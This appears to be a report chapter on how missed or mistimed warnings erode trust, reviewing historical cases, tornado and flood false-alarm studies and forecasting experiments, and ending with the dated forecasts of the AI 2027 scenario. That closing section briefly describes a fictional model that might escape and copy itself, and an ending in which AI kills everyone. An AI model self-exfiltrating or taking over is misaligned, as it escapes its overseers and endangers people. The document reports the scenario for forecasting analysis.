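The simplest reason to doubt a warning is that its date has passed. Sadat declared that 1971 would be the year of decision in his conflict with Israel, and when nothing happened, people stopped taking his threats seriously. The earlier calculations show that some loss of belief is correct, but the amount depends on whether the event had to happen by that date. If Parkfield's earthquakes had followed a strict cycle, every quiet year after 1993 would have made the next earthquake more likely. Sadat could choose any date, so the end of 1971 without an attack showed much less about whether he would ever attack.

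The harm done by the last false alarm can deter people from acting on a warning too early, even when they still believe the warner is right about the direction. In 1998 and 1999 Grantham (2012) asked about 1,100 investment professionals whether stock prices would return to a more normal 17 times earnings, and whether this would mean a major fall. All of them agreed that such a return would mean a major fall, and only seven thought it would not happen. Most went on buying, because a manager who leaves a rising market too soon may lose his job. Grantham estimated that clients tolerate about three years of poor results, and his firm, GMO, had been two to three years early in both Japan and the technology boom. Shiller likewise met a portfolio manager who agreed with his warning but said he would ignore it, since his clients and colleagues would not accept one man's opinion as a reason.

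People also took near misses as signs of safety. Dye seemed about to be proved right during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, but each time central banks cut interest rates and stocks recovered. Egypt called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973, so another call-up in the autumn looked routine. Every Ebola outbreak before 2014 ended after at most a few hundred deaths, and in May of that year new cases in Guinea fell so far that the outbreak seemed to be ending.

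A near miss is reassuring only if whatever stopped the disaster would work again. Rate cuts did not stop the stock market's fall from 2000 to 2002, and the health workers who had contained Ebola in remote villages could not do the same in crowded capital cities.

Listeners also questioned the motives of those who gave the warnings. The reporter Martin Crutsinger recalled that some Republicans in Congress accused Greenspan of trying to talk the market down. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* revealed that experts who helped write the WHO's advice on stockpiling flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. A review committee chaired by Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 campaign, found no evidence in 2011 that commercial interests had influenced the declaration, but criticized the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. Zeira later argued that Marwan had been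 a double agent, while Mossad maintained that he was genuine. The wrong date was poor evidence of bad faith, because even a genuine spy can pass on a plan that his president then postpones.

Some of the doubt was reasonable. According to Project Syndicate, stocks beat Campbell and Shiller's forecast because productivity grew faster, profits took a larger share of income and investors became more willing to take risks. None of these was obvious in 1996. People who thought a pandemic was unlikely in 1976 agreed with most of the experts, though the experts did not say so in public. Israel's leaders had less excuse in October 1973 because the evidence was strong, although much of it did not reach them.

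### Hindsight in choosing cases

Three of these four cases are famous because the event, or something like it, eventually happened. Many similar warnings are less well known because no such event followed, but any estimate of how often a late warning deserves belief has to include them.

Dye, who had warned about technology stocks, also predicted in late 2002 that British house prices would soon crash by at least 30%. They kept rising until 2007, then fell by about a fifth, which left them still well above their 2002 level. When Coggan interviewed him in 2005, Dye said, "As always, I think the crash is just round the corner." British stocks rose for more than two years after that. Someone who remembers only his warning about technology stocks will overrate him as a forecaster.

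Grantham's record is better but has the same problem. He warned of the Japanese bubble, the technology bubble and, in September 2007, American housing. But GMO's *Shades of 2000* (2019) reported that some of the firm's strategies had lagged the market for more than ten years and that its clients were again losing patience. In 2021 he warned of another bubble, and the S&P 500 fell by about 25% between January and October 2022 before rising again on enthusiasm for AI. Lichtenberg's *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis* (2026) reports that Grantham sees a "slim to none" chance that the AI bubble will not burst. His past successes are a reason to take that claim seriously, but investors who act on it could lag the market for years, as some GMO strategies did.

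In 1976 a seismologist warned that a great earthquake could be imminent in Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, and in 1978 Japan passed a law to prepare for it. Nearly five decades after the warning, that earthquake had not come. Earthquakes elsewhere in Japan killed thousands of people, at Kobe in 1995 and in the northeast in 2011. By comparison, Parkfield looks like a good forecast with a bad date partly because its earthquake came within twenty years.

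In 2005 David Nabarro, the United Nations official coordinating the response to bird flu, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The bird flu virus he feared did not start a pandemic, and the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic came from pigs. Counting the 1976 and 2005 warnings as early warnings of the 2009 pandemic credits them with predicting an event that neither described.

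The Israeli case is the hardest to judge, because the warnings before October look much clearer now than they did among the other reports of that year. Marwan had warned of attacks that did not come, and Egypt's army held exercises near the Suez Canal every autumn. A fair judgment of the decision not to mobilize would consider how often the same signs had appeared without a war. Given that record, some of the doubt in September would probably seem reasonable, but much less of it would by October 5, when most of the specialists already expected war.

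## Field studies of repeated false alarms

Tornado warnings in the United States are better evidence than famous cases of how much an ordinary false alarm weakens the response to the next warning. The National Weather Service issues many of them, about three quarters are false alarms, and researchers can compare places with many false alarms to places with few. Famous cases can't show this effect, since they are chosen because the event eventually came.

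### How forecasters count false alarms

A tornado warning covers a particular area for a fixed period. If a tornado touches down in the area during that period, the warning is a hit. If none does, it is a false alarm. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are false alarms:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives a national false alarm ratio of 74% for the five years to January 2014. The ratio leaves out tornadoes that strike without a warning, so forecasters could lower it by warning only when they were nearly certain, but they would then miss more tornadoes.

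The false-alarm *rate* is a different measure, which divides false alarms by all the occasions when no tornado came. Almost every hour in almost every county passes without a tornado, so the rate is tiny even when the ratio is high. The two are easy to confuse, and Barnes and colleagues published *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) to correct one of their own papers.

The false alarm ratio is only a rough guide to what residents experience. Until October 2007 the Weather Service warned whole counties, which are much larger than the area a tornado damages, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. A tornado anywhere in the county made the warning a hit, but most people there would have seen nothing. The Weather Service also has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, so people judge from what they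 see and hear.

### Deaths and injuries

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the cry-wolf effect in casualty records from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, holding other factors constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

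The national false-alarm ratio fell over those years, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that this reduced deaths by 4–11%. Warning more readily would catch more tornadoes but produce more false alarms. They estimate that these two effects on casualties roughly cancel, so the Weather Service could not have saved lives by warning either more or less often.

Casualties are indirect evidence, because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning. Unmeasured differences between areas could also explain part of the pattern.

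Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, applied a similar method to floods. They studied one disaster, the 2018 floods in western Japan, whereas Simmons and Sutter had data on more than 20,000 tornadoes. Among 127 municipalities, those with a higher false-alarm ratio had more deaths, injuries and property losses. Those with a higher share of missed floods did not have more damage, and they had fewer injuries.

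This result is much weaker than it looks. Kotani and colleagues had ratios only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities shared just four values, and almost any other difference between the four prefectures could have produced the same pattern. The researchers also had to calculate the ratios from the 2018 floods themselves and assume that earlier warnings had been about as accurate.

### What residents notice and do

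Trainor and colleagues surveyed households by telephone after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Interviewers called households in the affected county within about a month of each event and completed 804 interviews in all. The researchers compared what people said they had done with the county's false-alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. In the study's estimates, a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by the same amount as a ratio 38 points higher.

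Residents did not seem to know that their county had many false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were, and these perceptions did not predict what people did. People who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

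The results of other surveys differ from these and from each other. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The survey covered 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, according to a 2013 talk by Ripberger and colleagues. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found, according to Kotani and colleagues' summary, that the actual false alarm ratio affected neither perceptions nor behavior. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

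In a survey of 640 American students by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017), which Sawada and colleagues cite, the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each point that the perceived false alarm ratio rose. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) compared similar residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, who had received a heavy rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023. Those who perceived many false alarms were about as likely to protect themselves as those who perceived few. But *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) found that people on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate.

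| Survey | People | Do people notice more false alarms where there are more? | Do people act less where there are more? | Do people who perceive more act less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 804, United States | No | Yes | No |
| Ripberger and colleagues | 4,006, United States | Yes | – | Yes, in a hypothetical warning |
| Jauernic and Van Den Broeke | 640 students, United States | – | – | Yes |
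| Lim, Liu and Egnoto | 4,162, United States | No | No | No, they act more |
| Matsuda and colleagues | 419, Japan | – | – | No |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 997, Japan | No | – | Yes |

### Hurricane evacuations

A false alarm about a hurricane disrupts people's lives much more than one about a tornado, because they may have to leave home. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and then Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter, both geographers, began less than two weeks after Fran. They interviewed 271 people at shop entrances in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach, two South Carolina resorts.

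About 42% left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, and 76% did the same thing both times. If these figures describe the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran. Only about 3% left for Bertha and stayed for Fran, the change expected if the first false alarm had discouraged people from leaving again. Fran's greater strength may have hidden a small cry-wolf effect.

Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended and 21% said no. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms, and only a few blamed the recent false alarms.

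People seemed to be judging the storms for themselves. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, while 6–8% named the governor's office. Dow concluded that the false alarms had hardly changed decisions to leave, but that officials had lost much of their credibility as a result. However, the survey began after both storms, so it can't show how credible officials were before them.

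Forecasters still worry about the effect. Mackie recounts that before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Weather Service asked residents who thought the storm was "over-hyped and exaggerated" to be cautious anyway.

### Why the results conflict

The studies that found an effect of the actual false alarm ratio all compared places. These comparisons have the advantage over surveys of counting the people who died, but places differ in many ways besides their false alarms. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people in only 17 counties, so they had at most 17 different ratios to compare. An ordinary regression on 804 people will make the evidence look stronger than it is. The survey's response rate was only 11%, and 31% of the people reached were over 65, against 13% of the counties' populations. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their finding.

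The perceived ratio has a different problem, because it depends on trust as well as experience. Someone who distrusts forecasters may remember more false alarms, so a link between perceived false alarms and inaction does not show that the alarms caused the inaction. Lim, Liu and Egnoto found the opposite pattern, which attention could explain if people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often.

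Intentions also differ from behavior. Ripberger and colleagues asked about a hypothetical warning, while Trainor and colleagues and Matsuda and colleagues both asked what people had done in a recent event. Neither of these two groups found that perceived false alarms made a significant difference, but Matsuda and colleagues had only 419 respondents, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Phone records could settle some of these disputes, since they show movement without relying on memory. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) tracked 580,000 phones during the wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. Phone connections fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts, but later alerts had less effect. The fires were real, so false alarms do not explain the weaker response. People may tire of repeated warnings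 even when they are correct, or most of those willing to leave may already have gone.

Overall, the evidence suggests a moderate cry-wolf effect, but one much less certain than the large casualty estimates alone would imply.

### Warnings that nearly come true

If a tornado touches down five minutes after a warning expires, forecasters can be marked down for both a false alarm and a miss, which is known as the double penalty. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues objected to this all-or-nothing scoring and proposed a graded scale that puts a warning that misses by minutes in a different class from one that misses by hours.

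Many members of the public also reject the yes/no count, but their definitions differ mostly over whether someone was to blame. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not work out, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them mentioned lies. About 7% described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

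Watanabe and colleagues found that people also give credit to warnings that are nearly right about a flood's location and severity. Their survey presented residents with six stages of a flood, from rising water to damage in their own home, and asked which would make a flood warning correct. Residents tended to count a warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level, overflowed or broke its levee, even if the water never reached them.

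It is less certain that people give a warning credit when its timing is slightly off. Simmons and Sutter found in earlier work that tornado warnings saved the most lives when they came 10 to 15 minutes ahead. When the lead time was longer, more people died than with no warning. One possible reason is that people take a short delay for a false alarm and leave their shelter before the tornado arrives.

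### What carries over to rare, long-range warnings

The most important difference between tornado warnings and warnings about the next few decades is how often they are issued. Suppose a county has had ten tornado warnings, seven of them false. If the eleventh is also false, the false alarm ratio rises from 70% to 73%. By the estimates of Trainor and colleagues, someone who would have acted half the time will now act just under 49% of the time, a relative loss of about 3%. The relative loss for taking shelter is about 7%. These losses are close to the 6% limit in the earlier example of a forecaster deciding whether to warn of a 5% risk.

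When someone issues a warning only once a decade, each false alarm changes their record a lot. One false alarm after one correct warning raises the false alarm ratio from 0 to 50%, a change too large to judge from estimates based on differences between counties. Tsunami warnings are a closer comparison because they are rarer. Katada and Murasawa (2009), whose work Kotani and colleagues review, surveyed Japanese residents who had received a tsunami warning after a 2006 earthquake. They found that even a single false alarm could reduce people's intention to evacuate next time, but they did not observe what people later did.

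The public also learns within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, and about a quarter of warnings are correct, which can rebuild trust. Okumura and colleagues (2001), also in Kotani and colleagues' review, found that residents of Hiroshima relied less on evacuation advisories after a false alarm but more after a correct one. A warning of an event that can happen only once can't build trust this way until it is too late to matter. A forecast that spreads its probability over decades may never clearly become a false alarm, so listeners may pick a date themselves and judge the forecast by it.

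Complying with a tornado warning can also cost less than acting on a long-range one. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year, or less than $12 an hour. At that price, people can afford to shelter even when they think a tornado is unlikely. Acting on a warning about the next 20 years may mean changing careers, paying for a flood wall or accepting a new law, so people will reasonably want more confidence first.

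In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, a resident told Nautilus that after many false alarms she would wait to find out whether the siren was real, though she thought waiting was probably wrong. If the dam failed, a delay of minutes could kill her, but people who receive a long-range warning can nearly always wait another year without obvious danger.

Finally, a single agency issues American tornado warnings, so its record is easy to identify. Long-range warnings come from many people who disagree about the date, and a listener may follow whoever has not yet been wrong. People can apparently tell sources apart, since Dow's respondents kept relying on television forecasts while giving little weight to the governor.

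The finding most likely to apply to long-range forecasts is that people do not keep an accurate count of false alarms. If residents can't estimate how often the warnings they receive every year are wrong, few listeners will know the record of someone who forecasts decades ahead. Their impression of that record will probably depend on how much they already trust the forecaster, so the same missed date may damage the forecaster's credibility far more with some audiences than with others.

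## Experiments on trust after a wrong forecast

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many false alarms each person receives, so the differences between towns and between people that complicate the tornado studies matter much less. However, the disasters are imaginary and the losses are small.

### Do false alarms weaken the response to the next warning?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments and collected them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that a painful shock was coming and then canceled it. Every false alarm made people trust the warnings less, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. In some versions, volunteers also had three minutes and three successive warnings in which to protect themselves. Breznitz reports that most of those who acted did so right after the first warning.

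*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while alarms went off. For each student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most students answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so those whose alarms were right half the time ignored about half of them. This is a poor strategy, because someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones should answer all of them or none, depending on how the loss from answering compares with the loss from missing a true one.

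LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry wolf effect with weather forecasts. In their experiment, 354 students each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 winter nights, a player could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. By the cost-loss rule, players should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

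A computer program advised most players each night. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt, which changed the number of false alarms. The table uses the full results from LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), where the experiment first appeared.

| Program recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
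|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares players' choices with those of players who had no advice. A score of 1 means that the advice changed nothing.

Players whose program gave 38 false alarms instead of 29 trusted it less, by about a third of a standard deviation, and followed its advice less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Part of this reaction was good judgment, because the extra recommendations weren't worth following. The program that recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing made 11 more recommendations than the one that waited for 20%, and only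 two of those were for nights that froze. Following all 11 cost $11,000 and avoided $10,000 in penalties, so players who ignored them were slightly better off.

The program that recommended salt only when the chance of freezing reached 40% earned the highest trust rating but had no influence on players' decisions. It missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so players had to rely on their own judgment. A forecaster who gives warnings only when fairly sure may therefore earn trust without influencing what people do.

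Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or results. Roulston and Smith had suggested that warning less often could improve people's response, and this experiment gives that idea little support. However, all four programs were wrong more than half the time when they recommended salt, so the experiment can't show how people respond to warnings that are usually right.

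### How large is the loss?

A larger experiment, reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), measured how much 2,000 people in the United Kingdom would pay for protection, rather than whether they bought it. Each person played ten seasons. In each season they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all in extreme weather unless they had bought protection. A forecast gave the probability of an extreme season and included a warning if that probability was 60% or more.

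One group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. Participants learned how good their forecasts were only from experience. In the tenth season everyone received accurate forecasts, so any difference in what the groups then offered came from their earlier experience.

| Earlier forecasts | Points offered after a warning | Points offered without a warning |
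|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed events | 349 | 202 |

False alarms cut the amount people offered after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. That is 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. The false-alarm group had seen about three more false alarms than the accurate group over nine seasons, so each extra one reduced the response by 2% to 3%. That is below the roughly 6% at which an early warning stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

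The group with many false alarms could have reacted much more strongly. Only about 42% of their warnings had come true, against 75% in the accurate group. Someone who took those rates at face value and cared only about average winnings would have offered over 40% less. In about half the seasons, the forecasts also gave a 60–85% chance of extreme weather when the real chance was 15–40%. Nine seasons are a short record, so people had some reason to be lenient, but they gave the forecasts far more credit than the record justified.

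The effect also lasted, since false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. Recent missed events, however, mattered more than early ones.

Missed events also made people more cautious, even after a warning. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected missed events to undermine warnings, as false alarms do. A forecaster who stays silent before a disaster may therefore lose less influence than in the earlier example, which assumed that an unannounced disaster destroyed all her credibility. People did rate their trust in both kinds of faulty forecast lower, so this is another case in which ratings did not match behavior.

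### Does a stated probability protect the forecaster?

In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, the stated probability influenced final offers much more than past errors did. Even participants who had seen many false alarms offered more when the forecast probability was 80% than when it was 60%. Everyone was given probabilities, so the experiment can't show what happens without them.

In the road-salting game, half the players with advice also saw the chance of freezing. For the program that recommended salt at 20%, adding the probability raised trust from 2.42 to 2.83 and compliance from 1.11 to 1.20, though the rise in trust narrowly missed statistical significance. It also cut the expected cost per night from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect play. Showing a probability thus had more effect than reducing the number of false alarms.

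In another version of the game, LeClerc varied the size of the errors. The forecast low temperature was off by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. Players who saw only a temperature rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.14 out of 5. Those who also saw the chance of freezing rated it at 2.58 when the chance was shown as a percentage and 2.82 when it was shown as a number of days out of 100.

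Larger forecast errors made freezing harder to rule out, so players should have salted more often. On a set of nights when salting was the right choice, players given probabilities salted 64% of the time when errors were small and 72% when errors were large. For players without probabilities, the rate fell from 63% to 58%. They seem to have treated a less reliable forecast as a reason not to salt.

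The benefit of giving probabilities depended on players seeing accurate forecasts first. When the forecasts with large errors came first, probabilities no longer made a significant difference to trust or decisions. Players who started with those forecasts rated the later, more accurate ones 2.36, while players who began with accurate forecasts rated them 2.86. LeClerc had to leave half the rounds out of the main comparisons because many players ran out of money before the end.

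Bolton and Katok's laboratory game shows why a recommendation without a probability loses more trust. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens and there was no forecast, they took the risk about 77% of the time. Following a forecast that called for protection therefore meant departing from habit, as it does with most warnings. Students followed such a forecast 62% of the time when it gave only a recommendation, 88% when it gave only a probability, and 82% when it gave both.

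Bolton and Katok estimated the effect of past errors across all versions of the game. Each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds of following a call to change course by about 5% if the forecast included a probability and by about 9% if it did not. For someone who follows 62% of recommendations without a probability, one wrong forecast reduces that to just under 60%, a relative loss of about 4%. For someone who follows 88% of warnings with a probability, the relative loss is less than 1%. Practice raised the odds, so people followed such calls about as often at the end of the game as at the beginning.

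Explaining the advice did not work as a substitute. LeClerc gave one group of players the arithmetic behind the program's recommendations. He told another group that following the advice would pay off in the long run even if it failed on some nights, and compared it to tossing a coin a thousand times. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or results. Bolton and Katok told some players how they had calculated the recommendation, but these players still followed warnings less often than players who saw the probability. Both experiments used general explanations given in advance, so they don't test Mackie's advice to tell the public why a particular false alarm happened.

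Stating a probability can also make people less likely to prepare when the danger is real but unlikely. In LeClerc's experiment with larger and smaller errors, the penalty was $6,000, so players should have salted at any chance of 17% or more. On nights with a chance between 17% and 23%, players who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, against 51% for those who saw only the temperature. The few who described a cutoff put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the right level. A forecaster who says "20%" may keep her credibility but persuade fewer people to prepare. When warning of a severe but improbable event, she may need to state the losses the event would cause as well as how likely it is.

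### Trust before anyone knows the outcome

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people think less of advisers who admit uncertainty. In a series of studies, participants received advice, predicted uncertain events, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they tended to prefer an adviser who gave uncertain advice to one who gave a definite prediction.

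An adviser can be confident about a probability. "I'm 60% sure" and "I don't really know" may express similar doubt, but the first sounds as if the adviser has worked it out.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) studied published facts rather than forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They showed people figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words rather than numbers.

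These studies find that forecasters lose little trust by admitting doubt. The road-salting game measures the benefit, which comes later, after some forecasts have failed. A forecaster who states a date without any doubt to look confident gains little trust at first and risks losing more if the date passes without the event.

### "Unlikely" or 20%

The choice between words and numbers also matters when an unlikely event happens. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark studied this in *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019). People read a forecast that gave an event a low probability, learned that the event had happened, and rated the forecaster's credibility. Some forecasts said "unlikely", some gave a number or a range, and some combined words and numbers.

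Forecasters who had used only numbers lost the least trust after the surprise, and a range worked as well as a single figure. One likely reason is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so listeners hear it as a prediction that it won't. A 20% chance means that the event will happen one time in five.

Jenkins and colleagues studied a forecaster who played down an event that then occurred. A warner whose date has passed made the opposite error, calling something "likely" that did not happen. The same reasoning should apply, because "likely by 2030" sounds like a promise, while "70% by 2030" explicitly leaves a 30% chance that the event won't happen by then. But this is an inference from their result, not something they tested.

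### Does revising a forecast cost trust?

A forecaster with new information has to choose between updating the forecast and appearing consistent. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested how an update affects trust. Participants decided whether to close schools after seeing two forecasts of the same snowfall, one made two days ahead and the other the day before. Some pairs of forecasts agreed and others did not, and some were more accurate than others.

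People trusted the forecasts somewhat less when the second contradicted the first, but inaccuracy lowered trust more. In a 2023 follow-up, Burgeno and Joslyn found that a changed forecast raised trust, perhaps because it alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more careful. As in the road-salting game, including a probability reduced the loss of trust after an inaccurate forecast. Both experiments suggest that forecasters should not stick to an old forecast just to seem consistent.

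The two snow forecasts in these experiments were a day apart, and the outcome was known soon after. A long-range forecaster may revise a date many times before the outcome is known, and listeners may then start to predict the revisions. Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen called this the trend effect in *Forecasting forecasts* (2015). When people learned that experts had raised or lowered an estimate, they expected the next estimate to move further in the same direction.

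If a forecaster is rational, it is a mistake to expect her probability of an event by a fixed date to move in a predictable direction. If she expects to raise it from 60% to 70% next month, she should raise it now. Future revisions should come only from news she can't yet foresee, and their expected average is zero.

A median year, by contrast, can move later even when the forecaster's view of the world hasn't changed. In the earlier example of a constant 10% hazard, a forecaster who was certain that the event would come had a median year of 2023. If nothing happens in 2017, her median becomes 2024, and after another year without the event, it becomes 2025. Listeners who extend that trend can predict the next median correctly as long as the event doesn't happen, but they would be wrong to conclude that she keeps finding mistakes in her forecast.

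A forecaster can avoid this confusion by publishing the hazard along with the median. Her listeners would then see the same 10% each year, and could tell whether the date moved because time had passed or because she had changed her mind.

### When the event comes late

Most of these experiments can't show how a late event affects trust, because a failed warning in them can never come true late. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, if a warning fails, the season ends and the next one brings a new, independent risk. The rounds in Bolton and Katok's experiment and the nights in the road-salting game are also independent of each other.

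The experiments are also short. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' participants spent about ten minutes on their ten seasons, and Bolton and Katok's sessions took about 45 minutes. An early false alarm that still matters at the end of a session may not matter ten years later. Participants also learned the outcome immediately, while people who hear a forecast about the 2030s may forget who made it, or what it said, before its date comes.

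*Which forecast errors matter most?* (Sauter and Wapler, 2026) comes closer to testing lateness. Visitors to two open days at the German Meteorological Service read short stories on posters. In each story, the visitor had planned an outing and the forecast turned out wrong in one respect. Visitors graded each forecast on the German school scale, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

| What happened | Average grade |
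|---|---|
| The storm hit somewhere else | 3.17 |
| The event came later than forecast | 3.19 |
| The event came earlier than forecast | 3.28 |
| Rain came and went instead of falling steadily | 3.46 |
| The storm was weaker than forecast | 3.63 |
| The storm hit the visitor's location, not the one forecast | 3.69 |
| The storm was stronger than forecast | 4.08 |
| Rain fell steadily instead of coming and going | 4.35 |

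Visitors mostly gave worse grades to forecasts that got the kind of weather wrong than to those that got its timing or location wrong. In the terms used for long-range forecasts, they judged errors of direction more harshly than errors of timing.

Participants gave a forecast no more credit when the storm came late than when it hit somewhere else. In both stories the visitor had canceled an outing for nothing, and it made little difference that one storm eventually came. Preparing for a flood or a financial crash is different because the preparation may still be useful if the event comes late.

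The grades are only rough evidence. About 160 visitors graded the late event, and people who visit a weather service may know more about forecasts than most. Each error also had its own story, whose details may have affected the grade. In the early-storm story, for example, the visitor gets back to the car just as heavy rain and hail begin. None of the stories had a storm that failed to appear anywhere, and Sauter and Wapler did not ask whether people would trust the next forecast.

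In a direct test, researchers would give everyone the same warning, then have the event come on time, late or never. They would then issue a second warning and record who acted on it. If people judge a warner by Bayes' rule, those who saw the event come late should trust the direction of the second warning more than those who never saw it, and should allow a wider margin around its date.

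## AI 2027 and its revised dates

The best-documented AI warning with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April. They attached numbers to many of its predictions, later graded them, and explained each change to their forecast dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, who graded the predictions with him, leads the all-time rankings of a forecasting competition run by RAND. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text as a story.

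The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2025 its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, are useful but unreliable. OpenBrain then trains a model with 200 times the computing power of GPT-4, and learning to write code also makes the model a good hacker. China merges its own AI projects in mid-2026 to catch up. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model that might be able to escape and copy itself, and keeps the model secret. AI fully automates coding early that year, then speeds up AI research so much that by the end of the year it is far better than people at everything.

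The AI 2027 scenario has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and the AI kills everyone by mid-2030. In the other, they slow down and make the AI safe, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

### What the title year meant

*AI 2027* gives 2027 as its authors' most likely year for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2027 to 2028 shortly before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

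Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast. Lifland likewise put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 20–25%. Kokotajlo's estimate was higher but still below 50%, since his median was 2028. The website's front page did not explain the difference between mode and median until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

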